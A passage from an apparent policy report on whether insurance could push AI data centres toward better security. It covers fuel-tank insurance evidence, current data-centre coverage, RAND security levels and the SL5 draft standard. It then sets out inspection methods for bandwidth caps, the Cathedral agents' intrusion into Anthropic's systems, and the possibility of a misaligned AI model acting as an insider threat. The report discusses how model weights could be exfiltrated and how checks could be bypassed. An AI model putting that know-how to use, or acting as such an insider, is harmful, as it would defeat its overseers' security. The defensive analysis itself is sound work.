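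| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, as expected, because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Across some 26,000 sites, that means about 400 fewer leaks a year. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, the saving over eight years comes to about $400 million.

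The premiums were large enough to change what an owner did. Someone with three single-walled tanks that were 25 years old could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year, which was more than the roughly $2,700 that Yin and colleagues estimated it cost to do the work a year early. Under a state fund, replacing the tanks early did not reduce the owner's fee. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open and had fewer leaks, and the rest came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had leaked more.

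There are reasons for caution. Michigan began with more old tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, and the federal deadline may have had a bigger effect there. Owners might also have hidden leaks from private insurers, who raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because a buyer would normally test the site's soil first, and the fine for concealing a leak was $11,000 a day. They wanted other researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

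A more basic limit is that nearly every owner in the study had some kind of cover, so it doesn't show whether insurance made owners more careful than they would have been without it. It does show that insurance priced by risk did better than a flat-rate public fund, which gave owners almost no reason to be careful. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can do better than fines or safety mandates here, because small firms escape the fines by going bankrupt and ignore the mandates.

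The study is also weak evidence for inspection by insurers. State inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites a year in both Michigan and Illinois, so their visits do not explain the difference between the two states. The private insurers relied mainly on facts such as a tank's age, material and history of leaks. An owner could supply these on a form, and state records could help to confirm them.

Insurers were also freer than the state funds to refuse coverage. The funds were supposed to pay only for tanks that met the technical standards, but an EPA official told the researchers that administrators did not always enforce this. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left leaked fuel in the ground.

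### Where insurance made things worse

Trout cites several studies in which insurance failed or backfired. Cohen and Dehejia examined traffic deaths and found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Chen and colleagues found that companies with environmental liability insurance performed worse on pollution. A study of Chinese pollution insurance found at best a small improvement. Insurers of company directors often do little to prevent fraud or mismanagement.

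How well insurance prevents accidents may depend more on what the insurer can observe than on the size of the loss. Trout's explanation is that insurance tends to fail with frequent, minor pollution and to succeed with catastrophes, among which he includes leaks from storage tanks. The Michigan figures do not fit this very well. The average tank leak cost $125,000, and several sites in every hundred had one each year, whereas Trout elsewhere reserves "catastrophic" for losses above about $100 million. A tank's age predicts leaks and is easy to check, but an ordinary car policy tells the insurer little about how someone drives. When American drivers let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount, they became 30% safer, according to another study that Trout cites. Those drivers were already safer than average, and the 30% was a further improvement.

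### How a training cluster compares

The boiler inspectors and the factory mutuals dealt with hazards that a trained person could see or touch. A training cluster has some of these, such as batteries next to the chips, and an insurer's engineer can inspect them in much the same way. Annual visits are less suited to the controls on model weights. A boiler that passes inspection will probably still be sound a month later, whereas an administrator can open a new route to the weights in an afternoon, and thieves look for whatever the inspector missed. A limit on training runs is even harder to check by inspection, because an undeclared run uses the same chips, power and cooling as a permitted one.

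Repeated losses taught insurers which boilers and tanks were dangerous. Michigan still had more than 600 tank leaks a year even after its improvement. Thefts of AI model weights could be much rarer. If the world had fifty training clusters, each with a 1% chance a year of having its weights stolen, about five thefts would be expected in a decade. If inspections halved the risk, there would be two or three, and nobody could tell whether inspections or luck had made the difference. Some thefts might never be discovered. Nuclear insurers have managed with few accidents by relying on engineering analysis, but a reactor keeps much the same design for decades, while AI chips and their software change every year or two.

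Specialist insurers and mutuals account for most of the successes, and Trout notes that even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that they can reduce losses. The fuel tanks are an exception, since a large general insurer like Zurich could price them from a table. Model weights are more like reactors, because judging their security takes rare expertise. AI developers could form a mutual and lend it their engineers, as nuclear companies have done with their own industry bodies. They would find peer review more awkward, because they compete for the same customers and staff, and a detailed account of one company's weaknesses would be useful to its rivals and to thieves. When INPO began, most American utilities served separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes.

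High coverage limits matter less than the nuclear case suggests. Tank owners needed only $1 million of cover for each leak, but this was eight times the average clean-up cost, and the safeguard was cheap enough for the premium to influence whether owners adopted it. By that standard, the property insurance on a training cluster is large enough to justify a fire wall. Liability cover for stolen weights would have to be far larger, as in the earlier example of a $2 billion harm.

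When Hartford and the factory mutuals started, no law obliged owners to deal with them, so they reached only the owners who wanted insurance until laws brought in the rest. For the tanks, the law also gave insurers better information, since an owner who hid a leak risked a fine for each day it went unreported. The law already supports much of the fire and electrical safety of a data centre. An insurer of model weights would need similar legal support, such as the incident-reporting laws that Schwarcz and Wolff favour.

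## What do the insurers of AI data centres and AI companies cover and inspect today?

Insurers of AI data centres mainly cover fire, storm and other physical damage, and their engineers inspect for those risks. Cover for harm that AI systems do to outsiders is much smaller, and general insurers have been withdrawing from it. Few insurers therefore have money at stake in how well a site protects its model weights, and even fewer in what anyone trains there.

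### What a data centre buys

The owner of a new site first buys builders' risk insurance, which pays for damage to the unfinished works. Cargo insurance covers the chips in transit, and delay-in-start-up cover replaces income lost when an accident postpones the opening. Sedat Kunt of the broker Marsh explains in ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* that most builders' risk policies cover only the core and shell of the building.

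Property insurance takes over when the computers arrive, usually with business-interruption cover for income lost after physical damage. Equipment-breakdown cover, the modern form of boiler insurance, pays when a machine such as a transformer or chiller fails from an internal fault. Owners can add political violence insurance for terrorism and riots, cyber insurance for hacking, and liability insurance for claims by outsiders.

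Aon, another large broker, sells many of these together. A client can buy up to USD 5 billion of cover through its programme (Tarre, 2026, *Aon expands data centre insurance cover to USD $5 billion*).

| Cover in Aon's programme, July 2026 | Highest limit |
| --- | --- |
| Construction, delay in start-up, property and business interruption | $5 billion |
| Terrorism | $1 billion |
| Project cargo | $500 million |
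| Cyber and technology errors | $400 million |
| Liability to outsiders, outside the US | $200 million |
| Liability to outsiders, in the US | $100 million |

The property limit is fifty times the American liability limit. An owner can buy more liability cover elsewhere, but Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) still forecasts that liability insurance will bring in only 12% of data-centre premiums up to 2030, compared with 26% of all commercial premiums in 2024. The forecast excludes cyber insurance because it mostly covers the tenants rather than the data centre itself.

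According to Mondaq's *Beyond Bricks And Mortar*, the most common type of lease has the landlord insure the building and the tenant insure its own equipment. A single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips costs about $8 million, so the equipment can easily be worth as much as the building. *AI data centers face mounting insurance risks, Swiss Re warns* (Cueto, 2026) reports that a site costing $20 billion to build can double in value once the servers are in. When the landlord and tenant insure separately, the building's insurer may have no contract with the company that owns the chips, let alone with the one that owns the model.

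Business-interruption insurance normally pays only if something has been physically damaged, so it usually doesn't cover an outage caused by an employee switching off the wrong circuit. Hamish Ravindran of the broker Howden told The Business Times that in 18 months of searching he had found only three insurers that came close to covering such outages.

### How much of a site has cover

The largest sites need more cover than the insurance market can provide. Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026) cites figures from the insurer Zurich showing that the average value of an insured project rose from about $150 million to $3 billion in five years. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of a hyperscale site at $20 billion to $30 billion, and Swiss Re Institute says some campuses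 reach $50 billion when their chips are included.

Some large insurers will now insure a single site for a few billion dollars. For construction, the limit across the whole market is usually $4 billion to $4.5 billion, according to Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026). Kunt knew of only three placements above $5 billion.

Insurers have responded by setting limits near their estimate of the "probable maximum loss" instead of at full replacement value. The probable maximum loss is the largest loss that engineers think a fire or storm is likely to cause. For a $10 billion project, Kunt starts at $2.5 billion and adjusts after modelling the site. Limits for Marsh's very large data centres mostly fall between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion.

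The figure quoted earlier, that up to half of a campus may be uninsured, is probably too low. It seems to come from Patricia Kwan, an S&P analyst, who told Urosevic in *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says* that the insured part is "only a third, maybe at best half". That leaves between half and two-thirds uninsured. ENR quotes the same words but mistakenly summarises them as meaning that a third to a half is uninsured. S&P's written analysis gives no percentage, so this is one analyst's estimate.

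Individual sites can be insured for an even smaller share of their cost. Blum and Lederer cite a report that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had about $4 billion of cover when it was expected to cost $30 billion, which is 13% of the cost. Meta now expects to spend more than $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers*. If the cover has not grown, it is now about 8% of the cost.

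Despite this gap, an insurer with a $4 billion limit has nearly as much reason to prevent an ordinary fire as if it had insured the whole campus. Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) describes losses of $50 million to $100 million each at hyperscale sites, caused by damaged cooling equipment, welding and similar work, and power disturbances. The insurer would pay for all of a loss that size above the deductible. In a disaster that destroyed most of the site, the owner would bear the losses above the limit. ENR reports a Swiss Re estimate that a natural catastrophe could cost close to $10 billion at a single data centre.

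Competition for data-centre business could weaken insurers' demands. Aon puts annual data-centre premiums at $10.6 billion in 2026, and Swiss Re Institute expects AI data centres to generate about $91 billion in total by 2030. Howden's more cautious method gives $26 billion for 2024 to 2030, so these forecasts are uncertain. A risk manager at the contractor DPR Construction told ENR that insurers want to take part in these projects and have been willing to depart from their standard procedures.

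### What the engineers look for

The best-documented inspection standard is Property Loss Prevention Data Sheet 5-32, which covers data centres and is published by FM, a mutual insurer descended from Zachariah Allen's factory mutuals. FM's *Downtime doesn't compute at AI data centers* (2025) lists its subjects as construction materials, fire detection and suppression, cabling, storage, power, planning and security. FM notes that public authorities often write its data sheets into building codes, and owners must then follow them whoever their insurer is.

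Fire comes first because fire losses are so expensive. In an FM study that Cueto reports, fires made up 10.9% of data-centre losses by number but 42.3% by cost. Allianz Commercial attributes to fire well over half of the cost of about €700 million of claims from across the industry.

AI has made data centres harder to protect from fire. Operators now put lithium-ion batteries inside the server racks, where one faulty cell can overheat and set off the cells around it. Cables that once ran under the floor now often run above the servers in plastic trays that can burn, and the partitions that separate hot air from cold may burn too. FM advises clients to keep the larger battery systems outside the main building, fit very sensitive smoke detectors and install automatic shut-offs for electricity and ventilation. In 2025 its testing arm approved a detector that picks up gas from a failing battery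 before a fire starts.

The engineer spends much of the rest of the visit on cooling and power. Water damage is the most frequent cause of claims in Allianz Commercial's data, and FM tells clients to check liquid cooling systems often for leaks. Some coolants are also a fire risk because they contain glycol, which burns at high concentrations and temperatures. Sites that generate their own electricity also store diesel or pipe in gas, and the engineer has to consider these fuels together with the batteries and high-voltage connections.

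Engineers can do less about the weather once a building is up, so insurers have the most influence over this risk before the owner buys the land. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) estimates that over 40% of American data centre capacity may be in areas with significant to very high tornado risk. Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Powering AI Create Unprecedented Risk Accumulation Challenges for Insurers* explains that spreading the buildings out helps only up to a point, because a tornado can carry debris from one to the next.

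Property insurers also have some interest in keeping out intruders. "Wilful acts", which include crime and cyber incidents, are the second most frequent cause of claims in Allianz Commercial's data and the third most expensive. Risk & Insurance adds that the power, cooling and security systems are on networks that an attacker could reach. Someone who stops the coolant pumps remotely can damage chips as thoroughly as someone who attacks them physically, and a property insurer may have to pay, depending on how its policy treats cyberattacks.

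FM's recommendation most relevant to AI safety is a new risk review whenever the use of the building changes or a tenant installs its own equipment. The review is meant to address fire risk, but it would also bring an outsider to the site when a new company moves in, which is when more people may be able to reach the model weights.

FM can press for such things because high limits are scarce and it offers up to $5 billion. It has strict requirements for building design, and Kunt says owners who want higher limits need to draw on insurers like FM. An owner might argue with a smaller insurer about where the batteries go, but it has more reason to move them if that secures several billion dollars of cover.

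### Lenders, and firms that can do without them

Allianz Commercial calls comprehensive insurance a prerequisite for financing many large AI projects. If a borrower breaches its loan agreement by letting a policy lapse, the lender may buy the cover and charge the borrower, or demand repayment.

Lenders want insurance limits to match the full cost of construction, but insurers can't offer that much cover at a price that makes the project worth building. Captive International's *Hyperscale data centres push beyond traditional insurance limits* (2026) summarises S&P's view that, as a result, the available insurance may support only the part of the site's value that lenders think they could recover if things went badly.

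The more an owner borrows against a site with limited cover, the less insurance matters to the lender's decision. If a hypothetical $20 billion site had $4 billion of cover, a bank that had lent $3 billion could recover it all from the insurance after a total loss. A bank that had lent $12 billion would depend on the tenant continuing to pay, so it would probably study the tenant's credit more closely than the insurer's survey.

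A technology company that builds with its own cash may not need an insurer's approval. It may go without outside insurance because of the cost or because ordinary policies suit it badly. Kwan describes investors surprised by how much they must pay for insurance before a site has earned anything. S&P expects the largest cloud firms to keep covering much of their business-interruption risk through captives, because outsiders find it hard to estimate the cost of an hour's downtime, which depends on computing capacity, power use and links to other sites.

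Mondaq notes that when a tenant insures itself, the landlord has no third party to evaluate the risk or pay the claim. A landlord could write an engineer's visit into the lease to have the risk evaluated, but a landlord competing for a very large tenant may not want to ask for one.

A company that buys only partial insurance, such as $4 billion of cover on a $30 billion campus, will still get the engineer's visit and the list of repairs. But it already carries most of the risk, so it can more easily drop that cover if it dislikes the conditions. Charles-Marie Delpuech, Kwan's colleague, thinks one very large loss at a hyperscale site might be enough to lead companies to insure risks they now keep.

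AM Best's *Evolving Data Center Landscape Requires Insurer Innovation* warns that insurers may also have money in data centres through private credit. An insurer that has lent to a data centre it covers could lose money on both the claim and the loan if there is a fire.

### War and state attackers

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. An ordinary property policy would cover these losses after an accident, but normally not after an act of war. Property insurers have excluded war for generations because one war can destroy so many insured buildings at once.

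Owners can buy some of this cover back through political violence insurance, but in smaller amounts. The $1 billion of terrorism cover in Aon's programme, for example, is only a fifth of the property limit. Depending on its definitions, a terrorism policy may cover a drone attack by a militant group but not one by a government.

Cyber insurance has a similar boundary. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks, such as those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That rule would probably not exclude a spy agency's theft of a model by quiet copying, though some policies exclude more than Lloyd's requires. The more state attacks a policy excludes, the less the insurer gains from the defences at the top of RAND's scale, which are also the most expensive. An insurer that excludes state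 attacks will therefore probably settle for security that stops ordinary criminals.

### Cover for harm done by AI

General insurers have been removing AI from their standard liability policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and offences such as defamation arising from generative AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, to be used in company directors' and professional liability policies. According to the CSIS figures cited earlier, state regulators have approved most requests for such exclusions.

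An insurer may exclude AI risks even if it doesn't consider AI unsafe. If it covers ten thousand firms that use the same model, one fault could lead to ten thousand claims, and it has very few past claims from which to estimate how likely that is.

Specialist insurers now cover part of the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's that pays when an AI product performs worse than expected. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and its owner faced a claim. To sell such a policy, the insurer has to measure how well the product works at the start, which amounts to an inspection. A weakness already present at that point may not count as a decline.

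The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, combines insurance with AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. These are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside auditor reviews the company's policies and technical controls, and testers attack the product to see whether they can make it leak private data, invent facts or act without permission. The certificate lasts a year, and the tests must be repeated at least every three months.

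AIUC-1 certification involves a much closer look at an AI product than any property insurer takes, and its quarterly retesting suits software that changes often. The last part of the standard also covers protection against misuse in cyberattacks and in catastrophes such as biological attacks. But the certificate applies to a product that businesses buy. One requirement, on access to the systems where the model runs, helps protect the weights there. The certificate doesn't cover the training cluster where another company may have made the model, or that company's unannounced training runs.

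Frontier developers rarely publish what insurance they carry. The best-known figure is more than a year old: in October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true amount was much lower. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money or creating a captive insurer. Anthropic was using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

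Even the higher figure is small. In the earlier example of a $2 billion harm, the safeguard would save an insurer with a $300 million limit only $1.5 million a year. The insurer could reasonably ask for better login rules to save that much, but hardly for a security programme that costs tens of millions of dollars.

### What a property insurer gains from each safeguard

The largest insurance policies on an AI data centre cover property damage and hardly any of the largest dangers to the public. If a cluster burns down, its property insurers may owe billions of dollars, while most outsiders suffer nothing worse than an interrupted service. Those insurers owe nothing if someone steals model weights or carries out an undeclared training run, though either can endanger outsiders.

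Some safeguards still save a property insurer money and also protect the model or help show how its owner uses the chips.

| Safeguard | What the property insurer gains | What the public gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled entry to the chip halls | Less theft and sabotage of racks | Fewer chances to tamper with servers or take storage that holds weights |
| Isolated networks for power and cooling controls | Less risk that a hacker overheats the chips | One less route into the site |
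| Notice of new tenants and equipment | A chance to recheck fire and cooling risks | An outside record of who uses the site |
| An up-to-date list of racks and chips | Accurate values and quicker claims | A first step in checking what the chips could have computed |
| Multi-factor authentication for access to weights | Almost nothing | Harder remote theft |
| Limits on training runs | Nothing | Fewer dangerous or undeclared models |

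An insurer could reasonably require the first four today, and its engineers already visit the site. Adding a door log or an inventory of chips to their survey would cost little compared with a policy limit of several billion dollars. Only an insurer that covers damage caused by a stolen or undeclared model would have reason to require login rules and limits on training runs.

A broker might try to join the property and cyber insurers' interests by selling all the cover as one package, as Aon does. An owner that badly wants $5 billion of property insurance might then accept the cyber insurer's login rules. But different insurers may underwrite each part of the package. The property insurer would then have to turn away a well-protected building, and lose the premium, to enforce a rule that saves another insurer money.

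Fire safety and security can also conflict. Doors must keep thieves out but let staff escape and firefighters enter. FM recommends real-time monitoring of battery systems, but sending the readings outside the building requires a connection that an attacker might use. The survey itself is also sensitive, because dozens of insurers may see a detailed plan of the entrances, cameras and control systems before the owner is covered.

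## What can an inspector verify about a data centre's security?

An inspector can verify that a security measure exists, that its settings match the rules, and that it worked when someone tested it. These checks are enough to catch a careless operator, and they give an insurer fair grounds to trust that a site can keep out ordinary criminals. They cannot show that the site would stop a determined state, because an insurer cannot have a hostile intelligence agency test it and some methods of intrusion leave nothing for an inspector to see.

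### What each security level means

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from RAND (2024), whose *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND defines each level by the attackers a system should stop, and lists the minimum measures and tests for that level.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Tests RAND adds at this level |
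| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | External reviews, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Continual attempts to break in, including to the building, and an elite outside team that sees the designs and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Attempts to extract the weights, by testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
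| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least all of the above |

RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also warns that its lists are not a compliance regime, and that experts disagree about which real systems meet them. An insurer that only required an operator to "maintain SL3" would risk a dispute in court, so it would do better to write the individual measures into the policy.

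No AI company's security level is public. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that none had reached SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5, guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose members include security engineers from AI companies, published a first draft of that standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a site could meet all its requirements and still fall short of SL5.

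The building rules adapt ICD 705, which US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Staff enter through mantraps, small lobbies with interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Computers give off faint radio signals that an eavesdropper can turn back into data, so the shell must block them. The racks that hold the weights need a second shield that cuts the signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Nobody may bring in a phone or a camera. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must approve the most sensitive operations on the weights.

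The network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that are the only ones able to read the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only code that the operator has tested and cryptographically signed. A hardware device also limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the model would take too long even for a thief who had beaten every other defence.

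If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could send them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in 27 minutes. With a cap of one megabit per second, it would take 185 days. The draft lets the operator set the cap, but whatever figure it picks is suspect for two reasons. First, a thief who would accept a slightly worse copy might compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which cuts the 185 days to 46. Second, the cap has to be high enough to let the enclave's useful output leave. If 100,000 copies of the model each write 200 bytes of text a second, it must be at least 160 megabits per second, and the full weights could leave in 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest shrinking the output, for example by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.

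### Six ways to check a safeguard

Inspectors can check a safeguard in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What a pass proves | How long the result holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading policies | The operator has decided what should happen | Until the policy changes |
| Interviewing staff | The people responsible know the rule and describe it consistently | Until staff or habits change, often within months |
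| Walking the site | The equipment is there and in the right place | Years for a wall, perhaps days for a cable |
| Sampling logs and configurations | The sampled settings were right and the sampled records show no breach | Logs cover a past period; a setting holds until someone changes it |
| Testing controls | The safeguard worked against that test | Until the equipment or settings change |
| Commissioning a simulated attack | One team failed with the time, money and access it had | Until the system changes or attackers improve |

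Sampling finds common faults much better than rare ones. If 10 of an operator's 500 accounts break the login rule, an inspector who checks 25 at random has only a 40% chance of finding one. The inspector would have to check about 130 to reach 95%. A short program can check all 500, so it makes little sense to sample settings that a computer can read. The inspector should still watch the operator produce the list of accounts, in case some are missing.

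A simulated attack is the most informative method when it succeeds, because it shows the operator a real way in. When it fails, what it shows depends heavily on how skilled the attackers were. There is no agreed specification for how good they should be, so two insurers could each require a simulated attack and get tests of very different difficulty. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked writing such a specification as the second most cost-effective project in AI security. They also ranked auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance. (Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, as the paper discloses.)

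### Checking the bandwidth cap

The cap on outgoing data is a good safeguard to inspect because it is a single number, such as one megabit per second for an enclave that holds the 2-terabyte model.

The inspector starts with the written policy, which should state the data transfer cap, name the people who can change it, and explain what staff do when they need to move more data than it allows. Under the draft standard, they would have to carry the data out on an encrypted disk. The inspector then asks the network engineers how they moved the last large file. An engineer might mention a temporary second connection, which no policy document would have revealed.

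The inspector finds the device, compares its serial number with the purchase record and follows every cable that leaves the enclave. If even one cable bypasses the device, data can leave through it uncapped. The inspector then reads the device's cap setting and the history of changes to it, and checks the traffic logs. A cap of one megabit per second allows at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, so if 40 gigabytes went through the device in one day, someone had raised the cap or switched it off.

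An inspector can check the cap on outbound data more directly by transferring a 450-megabyte dummy file out of the data centre. This should take an hour, and if it takes a minute, the cap isn't working. The inspector should repeat the test with ten machines sending at once, because some devices limit each connection rather than the total. The inspector should also test the separate network that technicians use for maintenance. The draft requires tests of whether data can escape but lets the operator decide how often to run them. An insurer could set the frequency in the policy.

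In a simulated attack, the operator puts a dummy file the size of the weights in the enclave and gives an outside team a few weeks to get it out by any route, including carrying it past the guards on a disk. This can expose weaknesses unrelated to the cap, such as a guard who doesn't search bags.

These checks cover the enclave only during the visit. To monitor it afterwards, the inspector can put numbered seals on the device and its ports, and require the device to keep a signed record of every change to its settings. The most useful evidence may be a counter of all the data that has gone out. Even a working cap would let out almost 2 terabytes in six months, nearly a full copy of the model. If the counter has risen by only 300 gigabytes in that time, neither a full copy nor one compressed to a quarter of the size (500 gigabytes) has passed through the device. This holds only if the counter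 is accurate, and the counter would not register data sent through a cable that someone laid around the device after the inspector left.

### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Many technology companies already show customers and insurers two documents as evidence of security. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add subjects such as privacy or availability. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

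ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company has assessed its risks, has chosen controls to deal with them and keeps both under review. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

A company sets the scope of its own SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, its managers write the description of the system that the accountants examine. For ISO 27001, the company decides which sites and activities to include and explains any omissions from the standard's 93 reference controls. A cloud provider could legitimately hold both documents for its customer platform while its largest training cluster was outside the scope of either, so an insurer should read the scope first.

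Even a report that covered the training cluster would not show that the cluster could resist a state attacker, because neither scheme specifies an attacker. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has suitable controls for its own stated aims and risks, and whether it follows them. Neither scheme requires anyone to try to steal the weights. A clean report is still decent evidence of routine good practice, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. Such practice makes up a good part of what RAND's two lowest security levels require.

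Other American schemes have had similar trouble. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) cites a government watchdog's finding that audits of health-data security were too narrow to assess how well patients' records were protected. In the payment-card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check merchants missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious unresolved flaws received certificates. Mitch and colleagues compared seven schemes but could not establish which produced the best security, because so little public data exists on how well the covered companies are protected.

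### The intrusion at Anthropic

An intrusion at Anthropic in 2026 shows why the scope of an inspection matters. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for flaws in its systems, and a security start-up called Cathedral took part. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in business software made by other companies and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models.

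Anthropic confirmed in October that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic had cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral says it followed industry practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

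Both companies had commercial reasons to present the findings in a way that suited them. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something serious and Anthropic could have done much better.

If Anthropic's account is right, an auditor who examined only the protection of the weights could have passed the company the day before the intrusion without being proved wrong by it. An auditor who examined the whole company should have checked what each supplier's software could access. RAND includes a review of suppliers' security as early as SL2.

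The wider scope matters for safety as well as privacy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation. A rival with those ideas might build a dangerous model without stealing any weights. Infobae reports that in July 2026, three researchers from another security company, Hacktron AI, reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours.

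Cathedral's experience also suggests that a passed test can quickly go out of date. Its human researchers tried for several days and failed, and then its AI agents succeeded in less than 12 hours. The change of target may explain this as much as the change from human to AI attackers, because Anthropic told reporters that the early attempts were on its own software and that Cathedral turned to suppliers' software only later.

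### What an inspection leaves open

Compromised hardware is the hardest problem. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and to inspect critical components with X-rays and electrical tests. But if an attacker has altered ten of a cluster's 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 3% chance of picking any of the ten. If the attacker altered the design before the factory made the chips, all the chips would match, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Even unaltered chips may not be secure enough. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues noted that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host computer's processor, and that chip makers did not claim their chips could withstand physical attacks. The researchers do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

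An inspector can check that the operator vets its staff and enforces the two-person rule, but cannot verify how an employee will behave in the future. The draft would have operators rescreen their most trusted staff every 13 months, though it acknowledges that private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A misaligned AI model working inside the enclave could also be an insider threat, and this version of the draft has no measures specifically against that.

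An inspector may not discover a change made after one visit until the next. If inspections are annual and someone disables a safeguard on a random day, it will stay disabled for six months, on average, before the inspector returns. Quarterly visits reduce this to about six weeks, but copying the weights over a fast link takes only 27 minutes. Remote checks can help between visits. The draft calls for chips that can prove cryptographically which firmware they are running, so an inspector could check this every day without travelling. Proving what the chips have been computing is a separate, harder problem.

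### Who accredits the site

A government official accredits the secure rooms that American intelligence agencies use. The SL5 draft assigns this job to the operator's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An insurer would be relying on the word of someone the policyholder employs, however demanding the standard.

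The insurer could also send its own inspector, but the draft's security rules would limit the inspection. The operator grants the highest clearance, and anyone without it needs a constant escort who has it. The inspector could not bring in a phone, camera or wireless test equipment, and would probably have to test the bandwidth cap using the operator's machines, with one of the operator's employees present. An insurer that wants more independence should negotiate it before the policy starts, for example by having one of its engineers vetted in advance and keeping approved test equipment sealed on site.

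## What can an audit establish about how the chips were used?

An audit can establish how many chips a site has, roughly how much computing they could have done, and whether samples of the operator's declared work really ran. It cannot yet show that the chips ran nothing else. Researchers have used sensors to detect undeclared training, but so far only on single chips, on servers with up to eight chips, and in a simulation of a whole site.

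### Declared, undeclared and hidden work

A declared workload is the computation that an operator says its chips are performing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an auditor has to check that the operator described its declared workloads accurately, that the known clusters ran nothing else, and that the operator has no hidden clusters.

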